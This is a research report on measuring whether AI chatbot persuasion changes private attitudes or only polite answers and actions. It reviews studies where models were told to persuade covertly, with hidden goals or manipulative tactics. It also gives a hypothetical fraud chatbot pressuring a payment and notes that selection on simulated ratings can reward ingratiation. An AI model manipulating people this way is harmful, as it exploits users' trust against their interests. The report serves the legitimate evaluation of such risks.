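Payment gives people a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't help them recognise bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an unreliable assistant. The participants were psychology students who apparently received no bonus for correct answers.

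In the third of four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI model's advice on five of them. For the first four, the model was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95%. Some students discussed each question with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

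The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer on the fifth question:

| Type of advice | After four right answers from the assistant | After four wrong answers from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right. Chance could explain the difference between 38% and 48%. With feedback, students followed the unreliable assistant much less, which suggests that their answers depended on how much they trusted it. If they had been agreeing mainly out of politeness, its record should have mattered less.

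The hints showed which answer the assistant favoured but gave no reasons for it. Overall, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint, so knowing which answer the assistant favoured can't account for most of the effect. An evaluator of political persuasion could likewise show some participants a single sentence stating the chatbot's position. The comparison wouldn't rule out courtesy entirely, because people may feel more obliged to agree after a long conversation than after a hint.

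### Opinions without an answer key

Researchers can't pay participants for correctly answering whether the death penalty is just, because there is no answer key. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, studied mostly subjective claims, which have this problem. In one part of their experiment, participants instead discussed a real decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job. People presumably want to get such a decision right without being paid to, but politeness may still affect the view they report.

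Paying participants for accuracy can help measure whether they believe the factual claims behind an opinion. If a chatbot argues that a higher minimum wage won't reduce employment, researchers could pay participants for accurately forecasting employment after a planned wage increase. This would show whether the argument changed their expectations, but people with identical forecasts can still disagree about the policy because they value low prices and high wages differently.

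In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to pay for honest opinions, the Bayesian truth serum. Participants state their own view and predict how many others hold each view. An answer then earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 40% of participants say that they support the death penalty, but participants predicted 30% on average. Supporters then score log(40/30), which is positive, and opponents score log(60/70), which is negative. The scoring relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Supporters therefore expect more support than opponents do, so they should expect the average prediction to be too low. Answering honestly then gives them the highest expected score, and the same reasoning applies to opponents.

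The method is hard to use after a persuasive chat. Honesty is the best strategy only if other participants are honest too, and if many of them agree out of politeness, the scheme can reward agreement. Most participants would also have to trust the researchers' claim that honest answers earn more. The method might be worth trying in a pilot, but it gives less assurance than an answer key.

### Beliefs that the conversation never mentioned

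Researchers can also ask about related beliefs that should change if the persuasion was real. Someone persuaded that social media is making people stupid should probably become more worried about children using it. A participant who was only being polite has less reason to report more worry, especially if the chatbot never mentioned children.

Probability theory shows how large the second change should be. Call the claim that the chatbot argued for A and the linked belief B. If the arguments bear on B only through A, then

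change in belief in B = (P(B if A is true) − P(B if A is false)) × change in belief in A

The first bracket is the strength of the link. For someone who would think B 80% likely if A were true and 50% likely if A were false, the strength is 0.3, so raising their belief in A by 20 points should raise their belief in B by 6 points.

The condition matters because people can accept a claim for different reasons. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone that social media make people stupid by exposing them to many false stories. That person may have no new reason to think that short videos damage attention, so their view of short videos could stay the same even if they have sincerely changed their mind about social media.

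Moore and colleagues collected the kind of data this test needs, but used it to test software that simulates how people respond to persuasion. In 84 conversations, GPT-5 argued for or against the claim that social media are making people stupid, depending on the participant's first answer. Participants rated the claim after each message and rated several linked beliefs before and after the conversation.

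Their simulator represents beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of claims joined by probabilities like those in the formula. One language model proposed the links and another estimated their strengths. Across the main claim and the linked beliefs, the simulator's predictions were off by an average of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary language model without the network did almost as well, with an error of 0.145. Predicting a person's result from that of another person who started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151.

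Evaluators should use this test cautiously. The network barely improved the predictions, so the links that a language model rates as reasonable may not be the ones people use. People with similar starting beliefs also ended up about 15 points apart, so the test can only compare group averages and can't show whether a particular person was sincere.

A persuasion study could use linked beliefs in this way:

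1. Ask a separate sample how likely they would think B if A were true, and if it were false. This gives an estimate of the link strength from people like the participants.
2. Choose some beliefs with strong links and some with none. If every answer that sounds sympathetic to the chatbot's side rises, participants may be adopting a role instead of reasoning from a changed belief.
3. Check the transcripts and drop any belief that the chatbot discussed. Dropping it for everyone, in both groups, keeps the comparison random.
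4. Ask about the linked beliefs only after the conversation, in both the persuasive and control groups. Asking beforehand would show participants which answers the researchers plan to compare.

If the chatbot moves answers about A by 12 points and the link strength is 0.3, answers about B should move by 3.6 points. On a scale with an SD of 25, a study needs about 1,500 people to detect that. Finding out whether all 12 points or only half of them were private change takes about 6,000 people, even if the researcher knows the link strength exactly, because the predictions for B (3.6 and 1.8 points) differ by only 1.8 points.

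The test is most effective against answers given out of politeness to the chatbot. It is less effective against social desirability bias, because when A has a socially respectable answer, B often has one too, as in the 2024 conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand.

Moral views can be linked in a similar way when one principle covers several cases. If a chatbot persuades someone that it is acceptable for a manager to promote a relative who performs badly, that person should also become more lenient about a head teacher who favours a friend's child. But people apply their principles inconsistently, so if their view of the head teacher doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that they were insincere about the manager.

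### Implicit tests

Implicit tests are meant to measure an attitude without asking about it. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, using two keys. In one round, words about the death penalty share a key with pleasant words, and in another they share a key with unpleasant words. Sorting faster in the round with the pleasant pairing counts as a favourable association with the death penalty.

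The test makes it harder for people to please the researcher or hide an embarrassing view, because most don't know how to produce a particular score. Those who understand the test can still distort their score by slowing down in one round. The difficulty is knowing what a changed score means.

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change implicit scores, but usually by less than 0.3 SD. They generally had trivial effects on behaviour, and changes in implicit scores did not explain changes in behaviour or in stated attitudes.

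A private attitude, as defined here, guides people's unobserved choices, so an evaluator who uses an implicit score as evidence of one needs some reason to think that choices change when the score does. This meta-analysis found no such reason, though it may have missed a real connection, since most of these studies used one short session and noisy measurements can hide an effect.

An implicit test score is even harder to interpret after a persuasive conversation. Hearing about a policy's benefits for fifteen minutes could make pleasant associations come to mind faster, even in someone who rejects the argument. Conversely, a person might reluctantly conclude that the death penalty is necessary and still find it repellent. The test could then show no change, even though the person would now vote for the death penalty in a secret ballot.

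Implicit tests are also imprecise. If half of the variation in scores is noise, a true effect of 0.40 SD appears as 0.28 SD, and detecting it takes twice as many participants. The tests can still be useful in research on automatic feelings, such as whether a chatbot makes a brand seem more pleasant. For beliefs and policy opinions, researchers should treat them as exploratory at most, and shouldn't rely on a change in scores, or the lack of one, to decide whether a chatbot persuaded anyone.

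### The bogus pipeline

In the bogus pipeline, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971, researchers attach participants to an impressive machine and tell them that it can detect their true attitudes. To make this believable, they first have the machine "detect" answers they secretly copied from a questionnaire the participants filled out earlier. They then ask participants to predict what the machine will show about their attitude on the topic of interest. Participants have a reason to be honest because they expect the machine to expose a lie.

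The method discourages both hiding a view and pretending to agree. In a study published the same year, Sigall and Richard Page found that white American students described Black Americans less favourably when they thought a machine could detect their attitudes. This is consistent with students hiding prejudice in the ordinary survey.

The machine could introduce its own error after a persuasive chat. Participants have to guess what it will find, and someone who has just heard 15 minutes of arguments may expect it to detect that they were persuaded. People who are unsure what they think may be especially likely to expect this, and may also exaggerate an embarrassing view for fear of seeming dishonest.

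The bogus pipeline also requires telling participants a serious lie about their own minds. This is hard to justify in routine evaluations, and it would be difficult to make the machine convincing in an unsupervised online study. The method is best kept for small laboratory studies of sensitive topics where an ethics committee has agreed that less deceptive methods won't work. When researchers can't use payment to elicit honest opinions, measuring real actions, such as donating or signing a petition, is usually better.

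| Measure | Factual topics | Policy topics | Moral topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | Best choice if an answer key exists | Only for the facts and forecasts behind a policy | Unsuitable |
| Bayesian truth serum | Unnecessary if an answer key exists | Worth a pilot | Worth a pilot |
| Linked beliefs | Useful as a second check | Most useful of these measures, if the links are strong | Useful where one principle covers several cases |
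| Implicit tests | Unsuitable, since they don't measure whether someone thinks a claim is true | Exploratory only | Exploratory only |
| Bogus pipeline | Rarely justified | Small laboratory studies of sensitive views | Small laboratory studies of sensitive views |

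## Measuring what participants do

Participants can easily raise a rating out of courtesy because it takes little effort. Signing a petition, donating money or going to a clinic requires them to give up time, money or privacy, so researchers often treat such actions as proof that participants meant what they said in the survey.

### What a cost can prove

The usual argument assumes that people act only when they value a cause enough to bear the cost. But other people may also reward an action or frown on a refusal, so a more realistic condition for acting is

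value of the cause + social reward ≥ cost

Suppose a participant can give 50p of a £1 bonus to a charity and values the gift at 10p. With no social reward, they keep the money. If they would also pay 45p to avoid looking mean in front of the researchers, donating is worth 55p to them, so they donate. Raising the cost to 60p would stop this person, but it would also stop someone who sincerely values the gift at 55p. A higher cost reduces the number of people who act, but it doesn't show why the remaining people did.

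Social rewards can affect what people do as well as what they report. *Social Esteem Motivates Political Rally Attendance* summarises a field experiment by Gwyneth McClendon at an LGBT Pride event in New Jersey. Promising people social esteem increased their actual attendance as well as their intended and reported attendance. Ginzburg and Guerra (2023) offered people in a laboratory the chance to sign an online petition, asked others whether they had joined recent street protests, and then had both groups play games that measured trust and altruism. Pairs who had both taken part treated each other better than other pairs did, so some of the benefit of signing evidently comes from the other signers. People were also more likely to take part if they expected their peers to.

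Social pressure can also keep people from acting on their sincere views. *Why Are People Not Willing to Publicly Support Political Reform?* (Paler, Marshall and Atallah, 2018) reports a survey experiment with 2,496 people in Lebanon. When signatures were anonymous, 70% agreed to sign a petition against dividing political power by religious community. When names would be public, 50% agreed. Paler, Marshall and Atallah attribute the drop largely to fear of punishment by political leaders, family and friends.

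By this report's definitions, an action that others can see is an expressed attitude, just like a rating. Even a sincere action doesn't show that the person's attitude changed. For example, someone who has supported a charity for years may donate because a chatbot reminded them that it exists.

### Signing real petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of whether chatbots can change people's actions. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the voting system and the treatment of pigs.

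Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then talked to an AI model for about seven minutes on average. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim, while control participants discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone rated their support again and had the chance to sign. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they entered their first and last name and email address, agreed to receive the organisation's emails, and clicked a button.

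| Outcome | First experiment: effect of the AI conversation | Second experiment: effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Gave charity money to the petition's organisation over an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donated from their own study bonus | +8p, or 4.9% of the bonus | Not measured |
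| Clicked to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The bonus ranged from 50p to £4, and the effect on the amount given away was only 12p even in the groups with £2 or £4. Each click in the effort task earned the organisation 3p. The effect on this task depended partly on a petition about child poverty and was no longer statistically significant without it. The conversations therefore had a large effect on an action that required a minute and some loss of privacy, but small effects on actions that required money or tedious work.

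### Attitudes and signatures changed separately

The first experiment combined five AI models with three types of persuasive instruction, giving 15 conditions. The second compared eight persuasion strategies. If people signed because the conversation had changed their attitude, the conditions that changed attitudes most should also have produced the most signatures.

Conditions with larger effects on support for the petition did not reliably have larger effects on signing it. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

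Information had particularly different effects on the two outcomes. One prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence about the issue, the approach that earlier research had found most effective for changing attitudes:

| Outcome | Information about the issue | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | +0.20 SD | +0.07 SD |
| Signing, first experiment | +12 points | +13 points |
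| Signing, second experiment | +16 points | +20 points |

In the second experiment, information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Helping people make a specific plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose from all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. Learning had no such relationship with signing.

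The conversations changed attitudes mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who had. A robustness check indicated that supporters' limited room to move up the seven-point scale did not explain this difference.

This split limits what we can infer about the ratings from the signatures. If most of the people who changed their ratings weren't the ones the chatbot got to sign, the signatures can't confirm that the changed ratings were sincere. They also don't show that the ratings were insincere, because a person can come to favour a petition without wanting to give a campaign their email address. The correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so they don't show whether a person who changed their mind was more likely to sign.

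### Why the correlation might be missing

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion and mobilisation are different processes. Persuasion changes what people think, whereas mobilisation gets them to act on what they already think. Someone who has always wanted a different voting system doesn't need more evidence for it, but may need a reason to act today.

Other research has also found changes in behavior that owed little to information. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Bond and colleagues with 61 million social media users. Messages showing that a user's peers had voted increased turnout, while purely informational messages had no detectable effect. The successful messages may have worked by reminding people to vote or by putting social pressure on them.

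A chatbot trial in China comes closer. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. They gave parents in a random half of the school classes two weeks' access to a chatbot about vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. By the end, 7.1% of parents in those classes had got their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the others. Yet the two groups did not differ detectably in willingness to vaccinate or confidence in the vaccine. About three-quarters of parents had been willing from the start, and the chatbot could tell them about costs, clinics and booking.

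These parents also learned more about the vaccine, which may have helped them act. The researchers sent them a link to the chatbot every four days, and these reminders could have contributed too.

A second explanation for the petition results is compliance with a direct request. The chatbot worked towards asking for a signature, and the survey then offered the chance to give one. Control participants had the same chance but had not spent seven minutes hearing reasons to sign. One strategy, which raised signing by 20.6 points, led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to explicit pledges, so that refusing to sign would seem inconsistent. Supporters would find it easiest to comply because they already agree with the petition, so the concentration of signatures among them is consistent with both compliance and mobilisation.

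The experiments may also have missed a real correlation. Treating the conditions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment, −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, and −0.37 to 0.51 for the two pooled. A nearly perfect correlation is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still plausible.

The strategies in the second experiment also differed little in their effects on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. All of them came with the same instruction to seek a signature, which may have raised signing by a similar amount for each. Still, the test for differences between the strategies gave a value of 22.4, when chance alone would average 7, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in their effects was real rather than random noise.

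The result for information is harder to blame on too few conditions. A small sample of conditions can easily hide a correlation, but here the prompt that did well on attitudes did about four points worse than the others on signing, with a margin of error of roughly three points. This makes separate processes or compliance more likely than a hidden strong relationship. The existing data can't separate those two explanations, but further experiments could:

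| Test | If the chatbot mobilises supporters | If people comply with a request |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asks for a signature but gives no reasons and helps with no plan | Much smaller increase in signing | Nearly the full increase |
| Participants receive a private link, and nobody can see who uses it | Most of the increase remains | Most of the increase disappears |
| The organisation later offers to remove signatures with one click | Few people withdraw | Many people withdraw |

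For the last test, withdrawals among control participants who signed would show how many people change their minds anyway. To find a hidden correlation, researchers would need a different kind of study, with more conditions. They would need about 29 for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and more if each estimate is noisy. They should include some conditions that are likely to be weak, such as a single written sentence, to widen the range of effects.

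### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations in their contest between AI and expert humans. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers pitted them against Claude Opus 4.6, instructing the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

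The 2,888 participants had a text conversation with the AI system or a canvasser, or a control chat about a non-political subject. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The analysis adjusted for participants' age, political ideology, earlier support for the organisation and earlier willingness to donate.

| Persuader | Participants | Extra donation compared with the control chat | 95% confidence interval |
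|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI system therefore raised more than three times as much as the canvassers. The canvassers' effect is uncertain, partly because the control group had only 341 people, so this ratio is imprecise. The direct difference of 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p) is more reliable. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

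The comparison favoured the AI in one respect, because it took place in text and canvassers usually work in person. But it is still fairly strong evidence that the AI caused more giving in this setting. As with ratings, any misreporting that both persuaders cause equally cancels out in this comparison, but it can still distort the 21.3p effect.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and the difference between them had shrunk to 1.4p, with a margin of error of 3.6p. As with a fading change in ratings, this result doesn't show whether people first gave out of courtesy or conviction, and some may have felt they had already given.

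### How an action can be misreporting

Actions in these experiments are subject to some of the same pressures as ratings. Someone requests them, the researchers can see who complied, and the participants are paid to take part. A participant who thinks the study's success depends on signatures can help by signing. If the study gave participants the money minutes earlier, giving some of it back may feel more like cooperating than spending.

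Misreporting in an attitude rating can also carry over into the behavioral measure that follows it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers had Gemini 3 Pro argue about public policies in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers then asked participants whether they wanted to sign an anonymous petition and whether they would donate part of a bonus.

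| Outcome on policy topics | Argument cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, among people who began opposed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The differences between AI and the cards were statistically significant for switching sides and for the petition, but not for donations. The petition result does not independently confirm the ratings, because the survey offered each participant only the petition that matched their final rating, and the researchers counted signatures for the side that the AI or the cards had argued for. A participant who moved the slider past the midpoint out of politeness would be offered the petition for the AI's side, and could agree to sign it out of politeness too.

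The extra switching put about 6 to 8 more people in every hundred on the AI's side. If most of them agreed to sign, they could account for most of the 5-to-7-point rise in signing, whether or not they were sincere. Offering everyone petitions for both sides would have made signing less dependent on the rating.

The researchers had also invented the charities, and told participants to stay in the browser window to prevent them from looking the charities up. Participants who suspected the charities were invented had little reason to treat the donation as real. Using real organisations avoids this problem, but a persuasion study can then add real names to a political campaign. During the debriefing, researchers should offer to remove participants' signatures, which would also provide the withdrawal data described above.

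### Making actions more informative

An evaluator can't remove every social reward for an action, but can make those rewards harder to get. The simplest step is to leave the request to act out of the conversation. The chatbot argues for the cause, and the survey later offers both groups the same opportunity to act, in the same words. This measures whether changed views lead to action, but it is the wrong design for studying chatbots that ask people to do things.

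To let participants act privately, researchers can give each group its own link to the petition, shared by everyone in the group. The organisation then tells the researchers how many people signed through each link, without revealing names. Researchers can still compare the groups fairly, provided participants understand that nobody will trace their choice. Randomly giving half of each group a traceable link would show how much being observed affects whether people sign, as in the test of less traceable survey answers.

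**A delayed opportunity.** An invitation from the organisation a week later separates the action somewhat from the chatbot. It needs the same advance consent and concealment as a disguised follow-up. Few people respond to emails, so the study has to be large. If 2% of the control group and 3% of the persuasive group would sign, a study needs about 7,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A null result from a smaller study would be weak evidence that the chatbot changed no one's mind.

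Researchers can pay participants a bonus first and invite them to donate several days later, when the money has become part of their own funds. Participants should then feel less that the researchers gave them the money for a purpose. The delay will also reduce giving, including among people who were sincerely persuaded, so the control group needs the same invitation at the same time.

**A competing option.** People who want to look generous can do so by giving to any charity. In the petition experiments, participants could direct money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, instead of to the petition's organisation. A general wish to seem charitable therefore can't explain an effect on this choice, though a wish to please the chatbot still could, because it had spent the conversation promoting one of the two. For a disputed policy, the fairest alternative is an organisation on the opposite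 side, presented with equal prominence and in random order.

**Records held by someone else.** Participants may report an action they never took, so a record is better evidence than asking them later what they did. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, matched respondents to the official voter file and identified those who had misreported whether they voted. In the vaccine trial by Hou and colleagues, official records confirmed vaccinations for 17 daughters in the chatbot group and one in the control group, but the other 99 successes were appointments that parents reported themselves.

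A voter file shows whether someone voted but not for whom, so researchers can use it to measure mobilisation but not persuasion about the candidates. Whatever action they measure, researchers should ask participants about their support some days beforehand and report the effect separately for those who already agreed and those who did not. A rise in private, unprompted action among initial opponents would be much better evidence of changed minds than the same rise among supporters.

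## Combining the measures in one evaluation

An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot changed people's minds usually needs more than one measure. The choice of measures depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support, because some feared harms require people to change their minds and others only require them to give in.

### Starting from the feared harm

People vote in private, so if someone agreed with a chatbot only out of politeness, that politeness gives them no reason to vote the same way. To support a warning about elections, an evaluation therefore has to show a change in private attitudes that lasts until polling day.

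In fraud, by contrast, compliance is itself the harm, so an evaluator who subtracted it as misreporting would discard the main result. Suppose a chatbot posing as a bank's assistant gets a customer to transfer £500. The customer may have doubted the story throughout and paid because the chatbot kept insisting, but the money is gone either way. The same applies to someone who reveals a password, or to an employee who approves an AI agent's request just to end an awkward exchange.

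However, the evaluation should count only compliance with the chatbot. A participant may hand over money because the study seems to require it, a pressure that a fraud victim doesn't face. The evaluator therefore has to remove pressure from the researcher without removing the chatbot's.

| Feared harm | What has to change | Main outcome to measure | Social pressure to keep in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
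| A vote cast alone | Private attitude at the time of the vote | Answers in a disguised follow-up close to polling day | None |
| A payment, disclosure or approval given under pressure | Behaviour during the conversation | The act itself, with something real at stake | The chatbot's |
| People repeating a chatbot's claims in public | Expressed attitude | Posts under the participant's own name | The chatbot's and other people's |
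| A bad medical or financial decision made later at home | Private attitude, then behaviour | The later decision, from records if possible | None |

### What developers and public institutes measure

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed method of any developer. Its safety framework sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm as a result. That wording covers both changes in belief and compliance without a change in belief, so a test against the threshold has to support a separate claim about each.

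Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's test of the model before release. Of 610 people recruited through Prolific, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards that argued for or against a position. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and could then donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. The chatbot did better than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that the model was below the threshold. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome that a third of people choose, and are too small to split further for a demand treatment.

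The larger study by the same company, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people and added tasks about money and health. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a cautious fund and a risky one, talked to Gemini 3 Pro, and divided it again. They then decided whether to stake a $1 bonus on their new division, believing that the bonus could double or halve. Someone who had changed the division out of politeness could keep the dollar, so this decision is a better check on the rating than the petition described earlier. People who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake the bonus than people who had read cards. This suggests that the changes were sincere, though a long conversation may also make people more confident in whatever plan they already had.

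As a comparison, the flashcards have an advantage over a chat about travel because they are one-sided too. Both groups can tell which answer their material favours, so some of the demand effect cancels out. Any effect of courtesy towards a conversation partner remains, because the flashcard group has no such partner. Neither the study's main text nor the manipulation section of the Gemini 3 Pro report describes a demand treatment, disguised follow-up or other direct check on misreporting.

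Google DeepMind (2026) calls these experiments the foundation for its tests of new models. Its latest report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), again includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent external testing.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere measured attitudes on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. As Simon (2026) recounts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political topics with 19 language models, and their ratings moved by around 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Like the comparison with flashcards, the comparison with a written message is a partial check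 on demand but not on courtesy. The researchers also repeated the survey after a month, which is another partial check, but it has the same limits as any follow-up openly connected to the original study.

In Anthropic's April 2024 experiment, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, people rated a claim, read an argument and rated the claim again. In the control condition, the arguments attacked undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Ratings of these facts barely moved, so careless answering did not explain the changes in ratings of other claims. Politeness could still explain some of the change, because people might well pretend to be more open to a new policy even though few would pretend to doubt the freezing point of water.

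OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025. Until then, its system cards included tests such as MakeMePay, in which one model tried to talk another into handing over money. Such a test has no human participants who could misreport their attitudes, but it also can't measure whether human attitudes change. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates OpenAI's models on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assesses.

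### Why simulated participants inherit misreporting

A language model playing a participant costs almost nothing and can hold thousands of conversations overnight. Developers already use such models to count how often a chatbot attempts manipulation. For example, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduces a test of whether models will agree to argue for dangerous causes. Because an attempt is part of the chatbot's behavior, a researcher can observe it without knowing anyone's private attitude.

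Even this use has a weakness. In Google DeepMind's larger study, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies to real people when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Both rates were higher when another model played the participant. As in the study by Shen and colleagues, manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds.

Using simulated participants to measure belief change is harder to justify. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on discussions from r/ChangeMyView, where people publicly award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. The study paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with 3,016 that had not. Each model, playing the original poster, judged whether a given reply had changed its view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared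 with 50% for random guessing. They gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters.

Better simulators could reduce those errors, but even one that predicted every delta correctly would not reveal private attitudes. A delta is a public statement that the poster's mind has changed, and a poster may award one to be gracious or withhold one out of pride.

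The same problem affects simulators that researchers fit to survey ratings. With enough data, a simulator that minimises its prediction errors learns the average answer for each kind of person and conversation:

predicted answer = average private attitude + average misreporting

More data makes the simulator's prediction less noisy but doesn't remove the change in misreporting from it. If a chatbot changes private attitudes by 7 points and misreporting by 4, an ideal simulator predicts a change of 11 points. Testing the simulator on new participants would seem to confirm that prediction, because their answers include the same 4 points of misreporting.

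In a study by Moore and colleagues, a simulator did about as well as real participants by this standard. A language model read transcripts along with participants' reported beliefs and rated how human each participant seemed. Real participants scored 80 out of 100, the simulator built on a network of beliefs scored 81, and an ordinary language model playing a participant scored 65. The human data came from people who answered the same question after every message, which gave them repeated chances to show that they were listening. About half of them hardly changed their answers. The rest shifted sharply at first and then moved partly back. They may have had second thoughts, or their initial courtesy may have worn off, and the simulator would copy the pattern in either case.

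The choice of simulator also affected which persuaders looked best. A deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated participant 7.6 points toward its position, while the network-based participant shifted 6.9 points away from it.

Misreporting becomes more dangerous if a developer uses simulated ratings to train or select a chatbot. Suppose one style of argument changes private attitudes by 9 points, and courtesy adds 1 point to the reported change, while a more ingratiating style changes private attitudes by 6 points and courtesy adds 6. If the simulated ratings reproduced these totals of 10 and 12, the developer would choose the style that persuades less. Fitting simulators to answers from disguised follow-ups, or to choices made in private, would reduce this problem. Until such data exist, simulated participants are best used only to count persuasion attempts and to find faults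 in a study before people take part.

### A protocol, from the cheapest step up

The following design is for an evaluation that claims to show private attitude change. It assumes a rating scale from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, and a correlation of about 0.77 between the first and final ratings. The residual SD, which is the variation left after accounting for the first rating, is then 16 points.

Before recruiting for the main study, the evaluator runs a pilot with about 40 people to find out which answer participants think is wanted. The evaluator then writes down the direction and maximum size of the bias they expect misreporting to cause in the measured effect. This costs little and prevents anyone from choosing an explanation after seeing the results.

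Just before the final rating, a randomly chosen half of the persuasive group and half of the control group receive a weak demand treatment, a sentence stating that the researchers expect people shown it to express more support than they normally would. This is mainly new information for the control group, so if knowing which answer the researchers wanted was inflating the persuasion effect, the effect should be smaller among participants who read the sentence.

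Statisticians call the size of that change an interaction. It combines the averages of four cells, so with *n* people per cell and a residual SD of σ,

standard error of the interaction = 2σ/√n

An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of *d* points requires a standard error no larger than *d*/2.8, which gives

n = (5.6σ/d)²

For σ = 16 and d = 3, this is about 890 people per cell, or 3,560 in total. Three points is a sensible target because explicit requests moved answers by about 2 to 4 points in the online experiments by Winichakul and colleagues. The first rating matters a great deal for the cost:

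| Interaction to detect (points) | People per cell with a first rating (SD 16) | People per cell without one (SD 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,010 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 890 | 2,180 |
| 5 | 320 | 780 |

The weak wording may only partly inform the control group, so the evaluator also asks everyone at the end which result they think the researchers wanted. If the sentence doesn't bring the two groups' guesses closer together, the evaluator can't learn anything about demand from an unchanged effect. If the measured effect is small enough for demand to explain all of it, it is worth recruiting another 1,780 people for two more cells with the opposite instruction, so that the evaluator can calculate bounds.

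**A disguised follow-up and one unrequested action** are worth adding and need no new participants. If 70% of the original sample returns, about 2,490 people will take part, and the effect measured at follow-up will have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, assuming the residual SD has grown to 20.

Holding the follow-up at the time of the decision that worries the evaluator also makes the analysis much simpler. If the worry is a vote in four weeks, an evaluator who measures attitudes at four weeks doesn't have to work out how much of the decline since the conversation is due to forgetting and how much to fading politeness.

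Near the end of the follow-up, participants choose which of two real organisations on opposite sides of the issue should receive £1 from the researchers. The chatbot must never have mentioned either organisation, and the survey should record only group totals. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

**Use a list experiment only for a stigmatised view and a very large sample.** This is by far the most expensive step.

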